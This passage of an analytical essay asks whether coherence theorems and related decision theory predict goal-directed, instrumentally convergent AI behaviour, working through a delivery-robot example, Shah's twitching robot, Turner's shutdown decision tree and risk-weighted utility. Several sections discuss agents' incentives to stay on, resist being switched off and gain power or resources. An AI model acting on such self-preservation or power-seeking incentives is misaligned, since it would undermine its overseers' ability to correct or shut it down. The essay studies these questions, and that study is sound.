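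How often the agent meets an exploiter matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delivery robot makes 10,000 choices a day and one choice in a million leads it into a circle of trades that wastes 10 units of battery charge. It loses 0.1 units a day on average. If checking each choice for consistency took 0.001 units, the checks would use 10 units a day, a hundred times what they save. If one choice in a thousand led to such a circle, the robot would lose 100 units a day and the checks would be worthwhile. A simple rule that uses little charge, such as not buying back what it has just sold, might be better still, and the robot could follow it without having coherent preferences.

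Bales also looks at competing institutions. On a company board with three directors, two may prefer X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z and two may prefer Z to X, even though each director's own ranking is consistent. Boards still decide by majority vote despite strong commercial pressure to decide well, so either these cycles do little damage or majority voting has benefits that outweigh that damage.

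Computing imposes a more general cost. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies agents that make many choices at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets. He counts a way of choosing as *tractable* if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Suppose the investor doesn't mind which asset an income comes from. If P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture which implies that many important problems have no fast general solution, then maximising expected utility is tractable only if the utility function has the form

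u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the income from asset i. An investor with this utility function can decide about each asset without considering the others. But an investor who cares only about total income, and who is averse to risk, has a utility function that doesn't take this form.

This investor then faces what Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), calls a choice trilemma. For many objectives, including ones like the investor's, no way of choosing can be tractable, fit some expected-utility function and guarantee a fixed share of the best achievable payoff, though it can have any two of these properties. Some fast methods guarantee at least half of that payoff but violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, while a fast method that satisfies the axioms can't guarantee any share above zero. An agent with limited computing power could therefore become less coherent under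 pressure to do well by its own standard.

These results concern the hardest cases an agent might face. Camara considers a method that finds the best choice within a minute for 99% of problems but takes a year for the rest. An agent can run this method for a minute and settle for a worse choice if it has no answer by then. Such an agent isn't perfectly rational, but it usually makes the same choice as a strict maximiser. So the results count against exact coherence but allow a close approximation in common cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources.

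Making each decision separately can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose an investor first chooses between a sure gain of £48 and an even chance of £100, and then between a sure loss of £50 and an even chance of losing £100. Someone who is cautious about gains but gambles to avoid losses takes the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give an even chance of gaining £48 or losing £52. The opposite choices give an even chance of gaining £50 or losing £50, which is £2 better in both cases. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) reports that at least 28% of participants in earlier experiments made this kind of mistake. It also proves that anyone who considers sources of income separately, in any but a trivial way, can't always avoid it.

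The investor in this example may still satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a utility function that adds up a separate value for each result. The investor is coherent about pairs of results but loses money overall. If training penalises the loss, it will push the investor to consider the total, which takes more computation when there are many assets.

### What each pressure selects for

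Training selects for a high score on the tasks it includes. If the delivery robot's score depends on its battery charge, and its training includes traders who exploit its circular preferences, training will tend to remove those preferences. If it never meets such traders, or if its score ignores wasted charge, the preferences don't lower its score and may remain. The robot may then behave consistently in familiar situations but not in new ones. Training on a wide enough range of tasks might instead produce a system that explicitly maximises some utility function, even in unfamiliar situations.

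Engineers also affect which inconsistencies remain after training. If they penalise the robot for using computing time, training may favour a quick, inconsistent rule over a slow, consistent one. They might also want some inconsistency. For example, engineers who can't decide between several moral theories might let the robot pick one at random for each decision.

Training for greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make a system more coherent either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people violate. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, so its preferences can conflict in more ways. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* says that no animals, including humans, are coherent in the stronger sense of consistently pursuing a goal, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce agents that are.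 But animals and people developed under different conditions from AI systems, so they are weak evidence about what a particular kind of training will produce.

An agent that modifies itself makes changes it approves of by its current standards, and an incoherent agent may not approve of becoming coherent. Suppose Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, could design a successor with the same preferences as his, except that it prefers Memphis to Chicago. The successor would stop driving in circles, but it would also drive from Chicago to Memphis, which the traveller regards as a change for the worse. Bales uses this kind of case to show that removing a cycle can have a downside for the agent that removes it. The traveller may accept the downside if he drives in circles often enough.

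A milder inconsistency may be easier to remove. Grace imagines an agent that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She expects it to settle on a rate of, say, twelve and otherwise change little. This is plausible if the agent mainly wants to stop wasting balls. But if parts of the agent have conflicting goals, the part that controls the changes might resolve the conflict in its own favour.

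Market competition selects for systems that make money or help their owners survive in other ways. Levine gives the example of a trading bot that outperforms human traders even though its creators can't say what makes it profitable. Traders who refuse to use such bots may go out of business. The owners have a reason to remove inconsistencies that reduce the bot's profits, but not ones that concern things it never trades. The pressure to remove inconsistencies could grow if AI systems trade with each other and can read each other's source code, since a rival could search the code for preferences to exploit.

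Competition may therefore favour agents that are good at gaining and keeping resources without making all their preferences coherent. Grace expects it to encourage consistency mainly in how agents value resources that help them survive. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* likewise argues that instrumental convergence doesn't require extreme coherence. It argues that the US Congress, one of the least coherent organisations in a survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, would still pursue instrumental goals effectively if it had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. However, this example assumes that Congress already has much of the power it would otherwise have to seek. Company boards are a more ordinary example. Their votes can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, but they still raise money and insure their factories.

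## Whether coherence predicts any particular behaviour

If an agent's preferences are fully coherent, we can represent it as maximising expected utility. This doesn't yet tell us what the agent will do, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify what an outcome is. For the delivery robot, an outcome could be a *state*, meaning how things stand at one moment, such as the parcel being at the customer's house at six o'clock. It could also be a *history*, meaning the full sequence of the robot's observations and actions up to that moment. What coherence predicts depends largely on whether the agent has preferences about states or histories.

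### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence alone doesn't rule out any behaviour if utilities can attach to histories. His argument has five steps:

1. Take any agent and write down its policy, which here means the action it takes after each possible history.
2. Define a utility function that gives one point for every step at which the agent takes the action in that policy, and nothing for a step at which it does something else.
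3. The agent scores a point at every step, and any other policy scores less. So the agent maximises this utility function.
4. We can do the same for any policy, so learning that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't narrow down what it does.
5. Some policies are not goal-directed, in the ordinary sense of working towards a result. So coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour.

Shah's best-known example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Step 3 implies that it maximises a utility function perfectly, and there is no particular way to exploit it. It might even be intelligent. Shah imagines an agent that can predict how the world will develop and knows how to change it, but doesn't use this knowledge to choose its actions. He wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build such an agent. But that is a fact about what engineers would choose to build, and he discusses separately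 whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

On this view, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still useful because it describes how an agent with beliefs and preferences should act on them, but it doesn't show that an agent has preferences in the everyday sense. Shah points out that Omohundro's argument for AI drives doesn't show this either, because Omohundro assumes from the start that the systems have goals.

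*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. A natural place to look for that connection is the robot's behaviour when something gets in its way.

Suppose the robot can twitch once a second for 100 seconds, but a crate will crush it just after the third second unless it uses that second to step aside. If it keeps twitching, it scores 3 points. If it steps aside, it misses one twitch and scores 99. A strict maximiser of the utility function in step 2 would therefore step aside, so the robot that only twitches doesn't maximise that function.

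We can repair the argument with a small change to the utility function, so that the robot scores no more points once it departs from its policy. Stepping aside then scores only 2 points, and the robot does best by twitching until the crate lands. We can build such a function for any policy, as Shah's argument requires.

The unrepaired function describes a different robot, one that wants to twitch as many times as possible. It has the usual instrumental reasons to avoid crates, look after its battery and perhaps resist being switched off. An observer couldn't tell the two robots apart while nothing interfered with them. Both are coherent, but only the one that values the total number of twitches shows instrumental convergence.

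Preferences that seemed incoherent can also become coherent when outcomes include their histories. No utility function fitted the earlier robot, which preferred one certain delivery to a 90% chance of two, but preferred a 9% chance of two to a 10% chance of one. A utility function does fit if we count losing both parcels after turning down a certain delivery as a separate outcome with utility −1, and give ordinary non-delivery utility 0, one delivery 1 and two deliveries 1.2.

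| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| One certain delivery | 1 |
| 90% chance of two, after turning down a certain delivery | 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.98 |
| 10% chance of one delivery | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 9% chance of two deliveries | 0.09 × 1.2 = 0.108 |

The robot now maximises expected utility in both choices. This may be the right description, if its engineers taught it that losing a safe parcel is worse than never having had one. But if we can split outcomes whenever an agent's choices look inconsistent, no choices could count as evidence that it is incoherent.

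Shah also thinks that this freedom affects how dangerous a mistake in a utility function would be. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, and its designers accidentally give a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. This small error is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. People who worry about small errors usually mean errors about a broad concept, such as whether people care about their experiences being real. Shah thinks utility functions that depend on such concepts are a special group, and that all of them lead to goal-directed behaviour.

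### Counting states and counting histories

Alex Turner, first author of the theorems about power and reward functions, connects coherence directly to instrumental convergence in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*. "VNM" stands for von Neumann–Morgenstern, and a preference ordering is an agent's ranking of lotteries.

Turner shows that relabelling the outcomes in a coherent ordering relabels them in its utility function in the same way. The earlier theorems give a minimum proportion of relabelled utility functions that favour keeping options open, so the same minimum applies to the relabelled orderings. Turner concludes that, in the settings those theorems cover, coherence is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open.

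He also says that this convergence disappears if the outcomes are histories of actions and observations. A small decision tree without chance events shows why. The delivery robot first chooses whether to stay on or switch itself off, and then chooses left or right. If it is off, the model still includes the second choice, but that choice has no effect.

| First action | Second action | Final state | History |
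|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on | Left | At the first house | On, left |
| Stay on | Right | At the second house | On, right |
| Switch off | Left | Off | Off, left |
| Switch off | Right | Off | Off, right |

Suppose the robot's preferences depend only on the final state. There are six ways to rank the three final states without ties. "Off" comes first in two of these rankings, and one of the houses comes first in the other four. So the robot stays on under two-thirds of the rankings.

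If the robot cares about histories, there are four outcomes and 24 possible rankings. The top history begins with staying on in 12 of them and with switching off in the other 12. Swapping "on, left" with "off, left" and "on, right" with "off, right" turns every ranking that makes the robot stay on into one that makes it switch off. The robot no longer tends to stay on, although it can still reach the same places.

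The two counts differ only because "off, left" and "off, right" are one outcome in the first and two in the second. It would be odd for a robot to care which ineffective command the model lists after shutdown. If we ended each history at shutdown, this tree would have three histories and the figure would again be two-thirds. So the count over histories doesn't show that real robots are as likely to switch off as to stay on. As in Thorstad's Dreamland example, the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, and the right division depends on what the agent cares about.

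The same is true of Turner's positive conclusion. We can treat coherence as evidence that an agent will keep its options open only if we already think its preferences are about the right kind of outcome and are not much more likely to favour shutdown than a random relabelling would be. Both assumptions together let us get a prediction by counting rankings, but if we reject the first, we can't get one however coherent the agent is.

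### When only the final state matters

Shah's opponents can reply that they never had such strange utility functions in mind. John Wentworth and David Lorell similarly say in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) that coherence is about whether a system maximises utility "over some specific stuff", not over anything at all. Their theorem shows that coherence can rule out some behaviour once we specify what the utility is about.

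The setting is a deterministic Markov decision process, so the agent's state and action determine its next state. The process ends at a fixed time. The agent assigns a value to each possible final state, and nothing earlier has value in itself. A policy may depend on the current state and the time. If all the final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell set that case aside as trivial.

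They prove that some policies are not optimal for any assignment of values except one that values every outcome equally. Suppose the delivery robot can get from any of three places, the depot, the station and the harbour, to any other in one step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If staying at the depot is optimal, the depot must be at least as valuable as the station and the harbour, because the robot could have gone to either. The same reasoning applies to the station and the harbour, so all three places must have the same value. If the robot values one place more than another, staying put everywhere can't be the best policy.

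The general proof works backwards from the end. A state's value at an earlier time is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. Suppose the agent can move next to either A or B in two situations, and it picks A in one and B in the other. If its policy is optimal, A and B must have equal value at that time, and so must the final states that the agent goes on to reach from them. A series of such inconsistencies can require many final states to have equal value. The theorem excludes exactly those policies whose inconsistencies would require all the final states to have equal value.

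Inconsistent choices therefore don't always rule out a policy. Suppose the robot starts the day at a garage or a shop. From either place it can take the east road, which leads to the first house or a ditch, or the west road, which leads to the second house or the ditch. It takes the east road to the first house when it starts at the garage, and the west road to the second house when it starts at the shop.

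If this policy is optimal, the two houses must have the same value, because the robot picks a different one depending on where it starts. It also avoids the ditch on both roads, so the ditch can't be more valuable than the houses, but it may be less valuable. For example, the policy is optimal if each house has a value of 1 and the ditch has a value of 0. So the robot may care about staying out of the ditch even though it doesn't care which house it visits.

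Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to answer two further objections. The first is that nobody will actually try to exploit an incoherent agent. The theorem involves no trades, so it doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent. The second is that real agents are never exactly optimal. If an agent's policy only has to come within some small margin of the best achievable value, the agent can choose inconsistently between A and B only if their values differ by no more than that margin. For example, if the robot that always stays put is within 0.05 of the best achievable value, the values of the depot, the station and the harbour lie within 0.05 of each other.

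They stress that the result depends on giving no value to anything before the end. If we can choose the rewards for earlier steps freely, we can reward whatever the agent does at each step by enough to outweigh everything that comes later, and every policy is then optimal for some rewards. We could do this for the twitching robot by making each twitch worth three times as much as the next one. If the present twitch is worth 1, all later ones together are worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, or 1/2, so the robot never gains by skipping a twitch to save itself. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if an otherwise incoherent system fits some utility function, it must be mainly pursuing short-range objectives. (They don't accuse Shah of missing this. According to them, he knew that his argument was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point.)

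The theorem involves no uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell say that its proof fails completely if the agent is unsure which state it is in. It therefore restricts only how the agent ranks the final states, not how it should weigh a 70% chance of delivery against an 85.5% chance. The theorem also doesn't determine which final states an agent will prefer. A robot that heads straight for its off switch from everywhere on the map passes the test, because its choices are consistent with placing a high value on being off. To predict that most agents will avoid the switch, we still need an argument like Turner's or Tarsney's about the range of goals that agents might have.

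### Whether an agent ever faces the same choice twice

In the toy theorem, coherence rules something out because two different paths can lead to the same state. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo questions whether different paths ever lead to the same state in the real world. He argues against Yudkowsky's prediction that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to people.

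Ngo points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a single time, between hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns what we would see an agent with imperfect information do over time. To connect the theorem to the prediction, we have to decide whether the agent's preferences are about states or about whole histories, and Ngo thinks both answers cause problems.

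Ngo considers a traveller much like Omohundro's, who pays $50 for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley. If the traveller's preferences are about states, he has wasted $150. If they are about histories, he may simply like round trips, and any other sequence of actions could be explained the same way. Since Yudkowsky uses a case like this as an example of incoherence, Ngo infers that Yudkowsky doesn't mean preferences about histories.

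But preferences about states leave out some ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment might not show whether she had succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have disappeared. Ngo credits Shah with the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly also seem to care about both how things happen and how they turn out.

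Ngo finds further problems even if we consider only preferences over states. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. We could exclude agents that are indifferent too often, as the toy theorem excludes the extreme case, but we would have to decide how often is too often. We also see only a limited number of an agent's actions, and some bizarre set of initial beliefs will always make all of them sensible. We could require reasonable beliefs, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

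His most serious objection is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. Suppose you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later. Only the second offer leads to a state in which you have an ice cream and remember turning one down, so your choices can be consistent even though we would normally call them inconsistent. Similarly, the traveller who returns to San Francisco is older than before. People ignore such differences, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to.

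Adding detail to the toy theorem's states can make it rule out less. If the model keeps a tally of the years in which somebody read the author's book, her goal becomes a goal about the final state. One tally weakens the theorem only slightly. But if the states record everything that happens, each history leads to its own final state. Two different situations then never offer the same next states, so the agent can't choose inconsistently among those states, and every policy is optimal for some values that aren't all the same. The theorem is still true, but it no longer rules out any policy.

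Ngo concludes that Yudkowsky's claim is informative only if we count outcomes as different when they differ in ways people consider important, and add conditions about beliefs and indifference. The mathematical arguments don't cover these vague conditions. Ngo would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He has since added a note saying that he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, though he stands by the essay's overall argument.

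He may give up too soon, because engineers can often say which differences matter for a particular system. If a robot's training depends only on where its parcels end up, we have some reason to group together all histories in which the same parcels reach the same houses. More generally, we could treat two histories as the same outcome if nothing that shaped the agent was likely to distinguish between them. No training process is likely to reward one exact random sequence of twitches, so this rule would stop us from inventing a utility function that favours one. The predictions would then be informative, but they would rest on evidence about the training process and on the guess that the agent's preferences make the same distinctions.

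Another way to limit the possible utility functions is to prefer simple ones. *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* says that expected utility theory doesn't seem to predict anything by itself, and that even weak predictions require combining it with some notion of complexity. Shah similarly expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. A preference for simplicity excludes many invented utility functions. There are 2^100 possible sequences of 100 left or right twitches, and most have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. But it doesn't exclude the original twitching robot, because "always twitch" is a very short description. We also need to know whether the agent cares about something beyond its own next action.

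An argument for instrumental convergence therefore needs a premise about what the agent's preferences range over, for example that the robot cares where the parcel ends up and not just which way its wheels turn. There may be good evidence for this premise, since people usually build delivery robots to get parcels delivered, but that evidence would be just as good if the robot's preferences were slightly inconsistent. Neither coherence nor the pressure towards it that Grace describes establishes the premise, because an agent can become coherent about histories as well as states.

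## Weighing likelihoods without maximising expected utility

Suppose we have good evidence that the delivery robot cares where its parcel ends up. To predict that it will charge first, we still need to know how it uses probabilities. It can use them much less fully than a strict expected utility maximiser does and still favour steps that help it deliver the parcel.

### Stochastic dominance

One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if its chance of reaching any given level of value is at least as high, and its chance of reaching some level is higher. Suppose the robot can choose between two routes.

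| Route | Prompt delivery | Late delivery | No delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Hill | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The canal route gives an 80% chance of delivering at all and a 50% chance of delivering promptly, against 70% and 40% for the hill route. It therefore dominates the hill route for a robot that prefers prompt deliveries to late ones and late ones to none. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) describes dominance in terms of moving probability from an outcome to a better one. Moving 10 percentage points from "no delivery" to "prompt delivery" turns the hill route's probabilities into the canal route's.

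An agent *respects* dominance if it always prefers the dominating lottery. To do this, it has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, but it doesn't need to know how much better one is than another.

If a goal can only succeed or fail, there are just two levels of value, so plans can differ only in their chance of success. The plan with the higher chance dominates, and any agent that respects dominance prefers it. This holds however much the agent distorts the probabilities, as long as it keeps them in the same order. For example, a robot that overestimates every chance by half the distance to certainty would see 70% as 85% and 85.5% as about 93%, and it would still charge first. A robot that wrongly believed the charger was closed might not, because that mistake changes which plan looks more likely to work.

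If an agent has one such goal and cares about nothing else, respecting dominance is therefore enough to connect what Thorstad calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. When such an agent knows that a step raises its chance of success, it will prefer a plan that includes the step to one that doesn't.

Respect for dominance is a weak requirement. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) cites Tarsney's 2020 argument that it might be the only property that all reasonable decision theories share.

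Much of Tarsney's result about interiority also holds for any agent that respects dominance, because the better lottery in his proof dominates the one it replaces. The agent must still be able to count on choosing the better lottery later, which is harder for some agents that give special weight to risk.

### Risk functions and decision weights

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that an agent can reason well about means and ends without maximising expected utility. She defended an alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, in a 2013 book and summarised it in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017).

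Her example is someone choosing between a dull but stable job, with utility 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (utility 4), a 29% chance of great success (utility 6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (utility 7). We can think of it as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. The person is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of getting 3 more, a 30% chance of getting another 2, and a 1% chance of getting another 1. The expected utility is

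1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

so a strict maximiser narrowly prefers the start-up.

Buchak thinks people can reasonably differ in how much an improvement matters to them when they have only some chance of getting it. She therefore replaces each chance p with r(p), where r is the agent's *risk function*. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 3.10 and the person takes the stable job. If r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88 and they join the start-up. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

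In general, let the outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting outcome i or something better. The value of the lottery is then

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The economist John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility". As Easwaran explains, Quiggin wanted to describe how people choose, while Buchak's theory is about how it is rational to choose.

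If delivery has utility 1 and non-delivery has utility 0, the formula reduces to r(p), where p is the chance of delivery. Under expected utility, charging first is worth 0.855 and driving straight on is worth 0.70. With r(p) = p², the values are 0.731 and 0.49, and with r(p) = √p, they are 0.925 and 0.837. All three robots charge first, although the gap between the two values differs.

They would stop agreeing if r were flat somewhere. A robot that gave the same weight to every chance above two-thirds, because it considered them all "likely", would have no preference between charging and not charging. Buchak's summary only requires that r never decrease, but Easwaran describes it as strictly increasing, which guarantees respect for dominance. He explains that Buchak wants this because an improvement in any possible outcome should count for something, even if not in proportion to its probability.

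A *decision weight* is the weight an agent gives an outcome when choosing, which may differ from the outcome's probability. In rank-dependent theories like Quiggin's and Buchak's, it depends on both the outcome's probability and how the outcome ranks among the possible outcomes. Diecidue and Wakker give the example of a pessimist with equal chances of winning 30, 20 or 10. The pessimist might give the 10 a weight of 1/2 because it is the worst outcome, the 20 a weight of 1/3 and the 30 a weight of 1/6. If we replace the 20 with 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome and gets less weight, even though its probability hasn't changed.

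Diecidue and Wakker suggest two explanations for such pessimism. The person may irrationally believe that bad things happen more often than they do, or may know the true probabilities and deliberately treat bad results as more important. Either way, the person still prefers a higher chance of success.

### Weights that break dominance

An agent that transforms the probability of each outcome separately, without considering the outcome's rank, may prefer a dominated lottery. This is a serious problem for the approach, though it may seem simpler than taking rank into account. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, finds the approach in a 1948 paper by Preston and Baratta, in Edwards's work from 1955, and at the centre of the original prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

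Suppose the robot squares each probability separately. If all deliveries are equally good, charging first is still worth 0.855² = 0.731. But suppose that half of the deliveries it makes after charging earn a small tip, so that 42.75% of the time it gets a delivery worth 1.01 and 42.75% of the time a delivery worth 1. The value of charging is now

0.4275² × 1.01 + 0.4275² × 1 = 0.367,

which is less than the 0.49 for driving straight on. The tip has made charging strictly better, but the robot no longer charges.

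A robot that takes the square root of each outcome's probability separately makes the opposite mistake. Suppose it values an unscratched delivery at 1, but half of the deliveries it makes by driving straight on arrive scratched and are worth 0.99. Driving straight on is now worth √0.35 × 1 + √0.35 × 0.99 = 1.18, more than the 0.925 for charging, so the robot drives straight on because some of its deliveries have become worse.

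The mistake comes from giving two outcomes a different total weight than they would have as a single outcome. Diecidue and Wakker prove that fixing this by requiring the weights of all the outcomes to add up to 1 leads back to expected utility. Under this requirement, outcomes with probabilities p and q always have the same total weight as a single outcome with probability p + q, and the only increasing weights with this property are the probabilities themselves.

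Quiggin's solution was to transform the chance of getting an outcome *or anything better*, as in the formula above. With r(p) = p², charging for a possible tip is worth 0.731 + 0.01 × 0.4275² = 0.733. The tip makes charging slightly more attractive, as it should.

These examples show that some ways of distorting probabilities weaken instrumental convergence. A robot that weights outcomes separately can reject a useful step just because it leads to several slightly different kinds of success. That could matter for means such as money, which can help an agent succeed in many ways.

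### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) adopted the rank-dependent approach in a new version of prospect theory, presented in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. In this version, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present wealth. Losses matter more to them than gains of the same size, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. The theory assigns decision weights to gains and losses separately, starting from the most extreme results of each. The new version satisfies stochastic dominance, whereas the original relied on people discarding obviously dominated options before they evaluated the rest.

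Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. For various chances of winning $100, the table gives the median sure amount that the students considered equally good.

| Chance of winning $100 | Equally good sure amount |
|---|---|
| 5% | $14 |
| 25% | $25 |
| 50% | $36 |
| 75% | $52 |
| 95% | $78 |

Raising the chance from 5% to 25% adds only $11 to the sure amount, while raising it from 75% to 95% adds $26, so the students weren't treating probabilities as a strict maximiser of expected winnings would. But the sure amount rises at every step, which is all that an agent needs to prefer the likelier of two routes to the same prize. The sample is small and the figures are medians, so they don't show that each student's sure amount rose at every step, and individual answers to repeated questions varied quite a lot.

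To describe the weights, Tversky and Kahneman used the function

w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It gives too much weight to small chances and too little to moderate and large ones. If the delivery robot used the function for gains, charging first would be worth 0.659 and driving straight on 0.534, so it would charge.

The same weights explain why the earlier robot violates independence. It prefers one certain delivery to a 90% chance of two, but prefers a 9% chance of two to a 10% chance of one. Suppose two deliveries are worth 1.2 times as much as one. A 90% chance of two is then worth w(0.9) × 1.2 = 0.85, less than the 1 for a certain delivery. A 9% chance of two is worth 0.212, more than the 0.186 for a 10% chance of one. The robot still responds to a higher chance of success as reliably as a strict maximiser does.

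People sometimes choose a dominated option because its inferiority isn't obvious, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that their new theory can't explain these choices. An 85.5% chance of delivery is obviously better than a 70% chance, but the robot first has to work out the 85.5% from the two stages of its journey. An agent that finds such calculations difficult may miss a useful step, even if it would take the step once shown the figures.

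### A charger that can wreck the robot

Dominance cannot always rank two plans when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose that in the 5% of cases where the robot fails to reach the charger, it rolls into a canal and breaks. Breaking has utility −d, where d > 0, while ordinary non-delivery still has utility 0 and delivery has utility 1. Charging raises the chance of delivery but also the chance of breaking, so neither plan dominates.

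| Plan | Delivery (1) | Non-delivery (0) | Wreck (−d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge first | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Drive straight on | 70% | 30% | 0% |

A strict maximiser charges first if 0.855 − 0.05d is greater than 0.70, which means that d must be below 3.10. With Buchak's rule, the wreck has a decision weight of 1 − r(0.95), and the better chance of delivery is worth r(0.855) − r(0.70). The robot therefore charges first if d is below

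[r(0.855) − r(0.70)] ÷ [1 − r(0.95)].

With r(p) = p², this limit is 0.241 ÷ 0.0975 = 2.47. The robot gives the wreck nearly twice the weight that a strict maximiser would, but it also gives more weight to raising the chance of delivery from 70% to 85.5%, so the limit falls by only a fifth. With r(p) = √p, the wreck's decision weight is only about 2.5% and the limit is 3.48.

Caution can also favour charging. In the earlier example, the robot can't break, but stopping to charge makes the parcel late. Charging is the safer plan because it makes the robot more likely to deliver the parcel at all. The next table compares the two cases, with a prompt delivery still worth 1.

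| Risk function | Charges if a late delivery is worth more than | Charges despite the risk of a wreck if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | 0.67 | 2.47 |
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 0.82 | 3.10 |
| r(p) = √p | 0.90 | 3.48 |

If a late delivery is worth 0.8, the cautious robot stops to charge and the other two drive straight on. If a wreck means a loss of 2.8, the cautious robot drives straight on and the other two charge. So whether risk-averse agents seek resources more or less than other agents depends on whether the resources protect them from failure or expose them to something worse.

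A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels for years has reason both to get electricity and to avoid damage, two familiar convergent means that conflict when the trip to the charger could wreck it. If a wreck would make it lose the equivalent of four later deliveries, none of the robots in the table would risk the trip.

Prospect theory gives a much lower limit. Let delivery be a gain of 1, non-delivery the reference point and a wreck a loss of d. With Tversky and Kahneman's median figures, the 5% chance of a wreck has a decision weight of about 11%, and the better chance of delivery is worth only 0.125. These weights alone lower the limit to 1.12. Losses also count 2.25 times as much as gains, and with the theory's curved value scale included, the robot charges only if d is below about 0.45.

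Changing the reference point changes this result. If the robot regards delivery as normal, non-delivery is a loss of 1 and a wreck is a loss of 1 + d. Both plans now risk a loss, and the limit rises to about 1.24. An observer would therefore need to know what the robot regards as normal as well as what it wants. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the figures used here from people's choices about money, so they illustrate how much weighting can matter but aren't evidence of how an AI system would weigh a wreck.

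The same reasoning applies to gaining power. In the earlier example based on Tarsney's framework, a strict maximiser gives up a sure 0.7 for an option worth 0.8 if the risk of getting 0 is below 12.5%. If these are the utilities of definite outcomes, an agent with r(p) = p² accepts only risks below about 6.5%, while one with r(p) = √p accepts risks up to about 23%. All three would take the better option if it carried no risk. Weighting changes how much risk an agent will accept to gain a useful means, but it does not change the appeal of a means that simply raises the agent's chance of success.

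Agents' responses to very small risks are harder to predict. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. An agent that ignored a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would accept that risk for almost any benefit, while one that overweighted it might give up a large benefit to avoid it.

### Worst outcomes and unknown probabilities

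The most cautious rule in common use is *maximin*, under which an agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A robot that follows it never charges if charging could land it in the canal, even if a wreck is only slightly worse than an ordinary failure. The worst result of charging is −d, and the worst result of driving straight on is 0.

Maximin also fails in the simple case without a wreck. Non-delivery is the worst result of both plans, so the robot is indifferent between an 85.5% chance of delivery and a 70% chance, and would be indifferent even between 99% and 1%. The rule violates stochastic dominance, and an agent that follows it has no reason to take a step that makes success more likely but not certain.

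Easwaran shows that extreme caution doesn't have to have this effect. He lets the risk function rise to infinity as p approaches 1, for example by using

R(p) = −log(1 − p).

The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so an agent that follows this rule always prefers the option with the better worst outcome. If the worst outcomes are equal, they cancel out and the agent compares the remaining outcomes. In the case without a wreck, charging is worth about 1.93 and driving straight on about 1.20 (using natural logarithms), so the robot charges.

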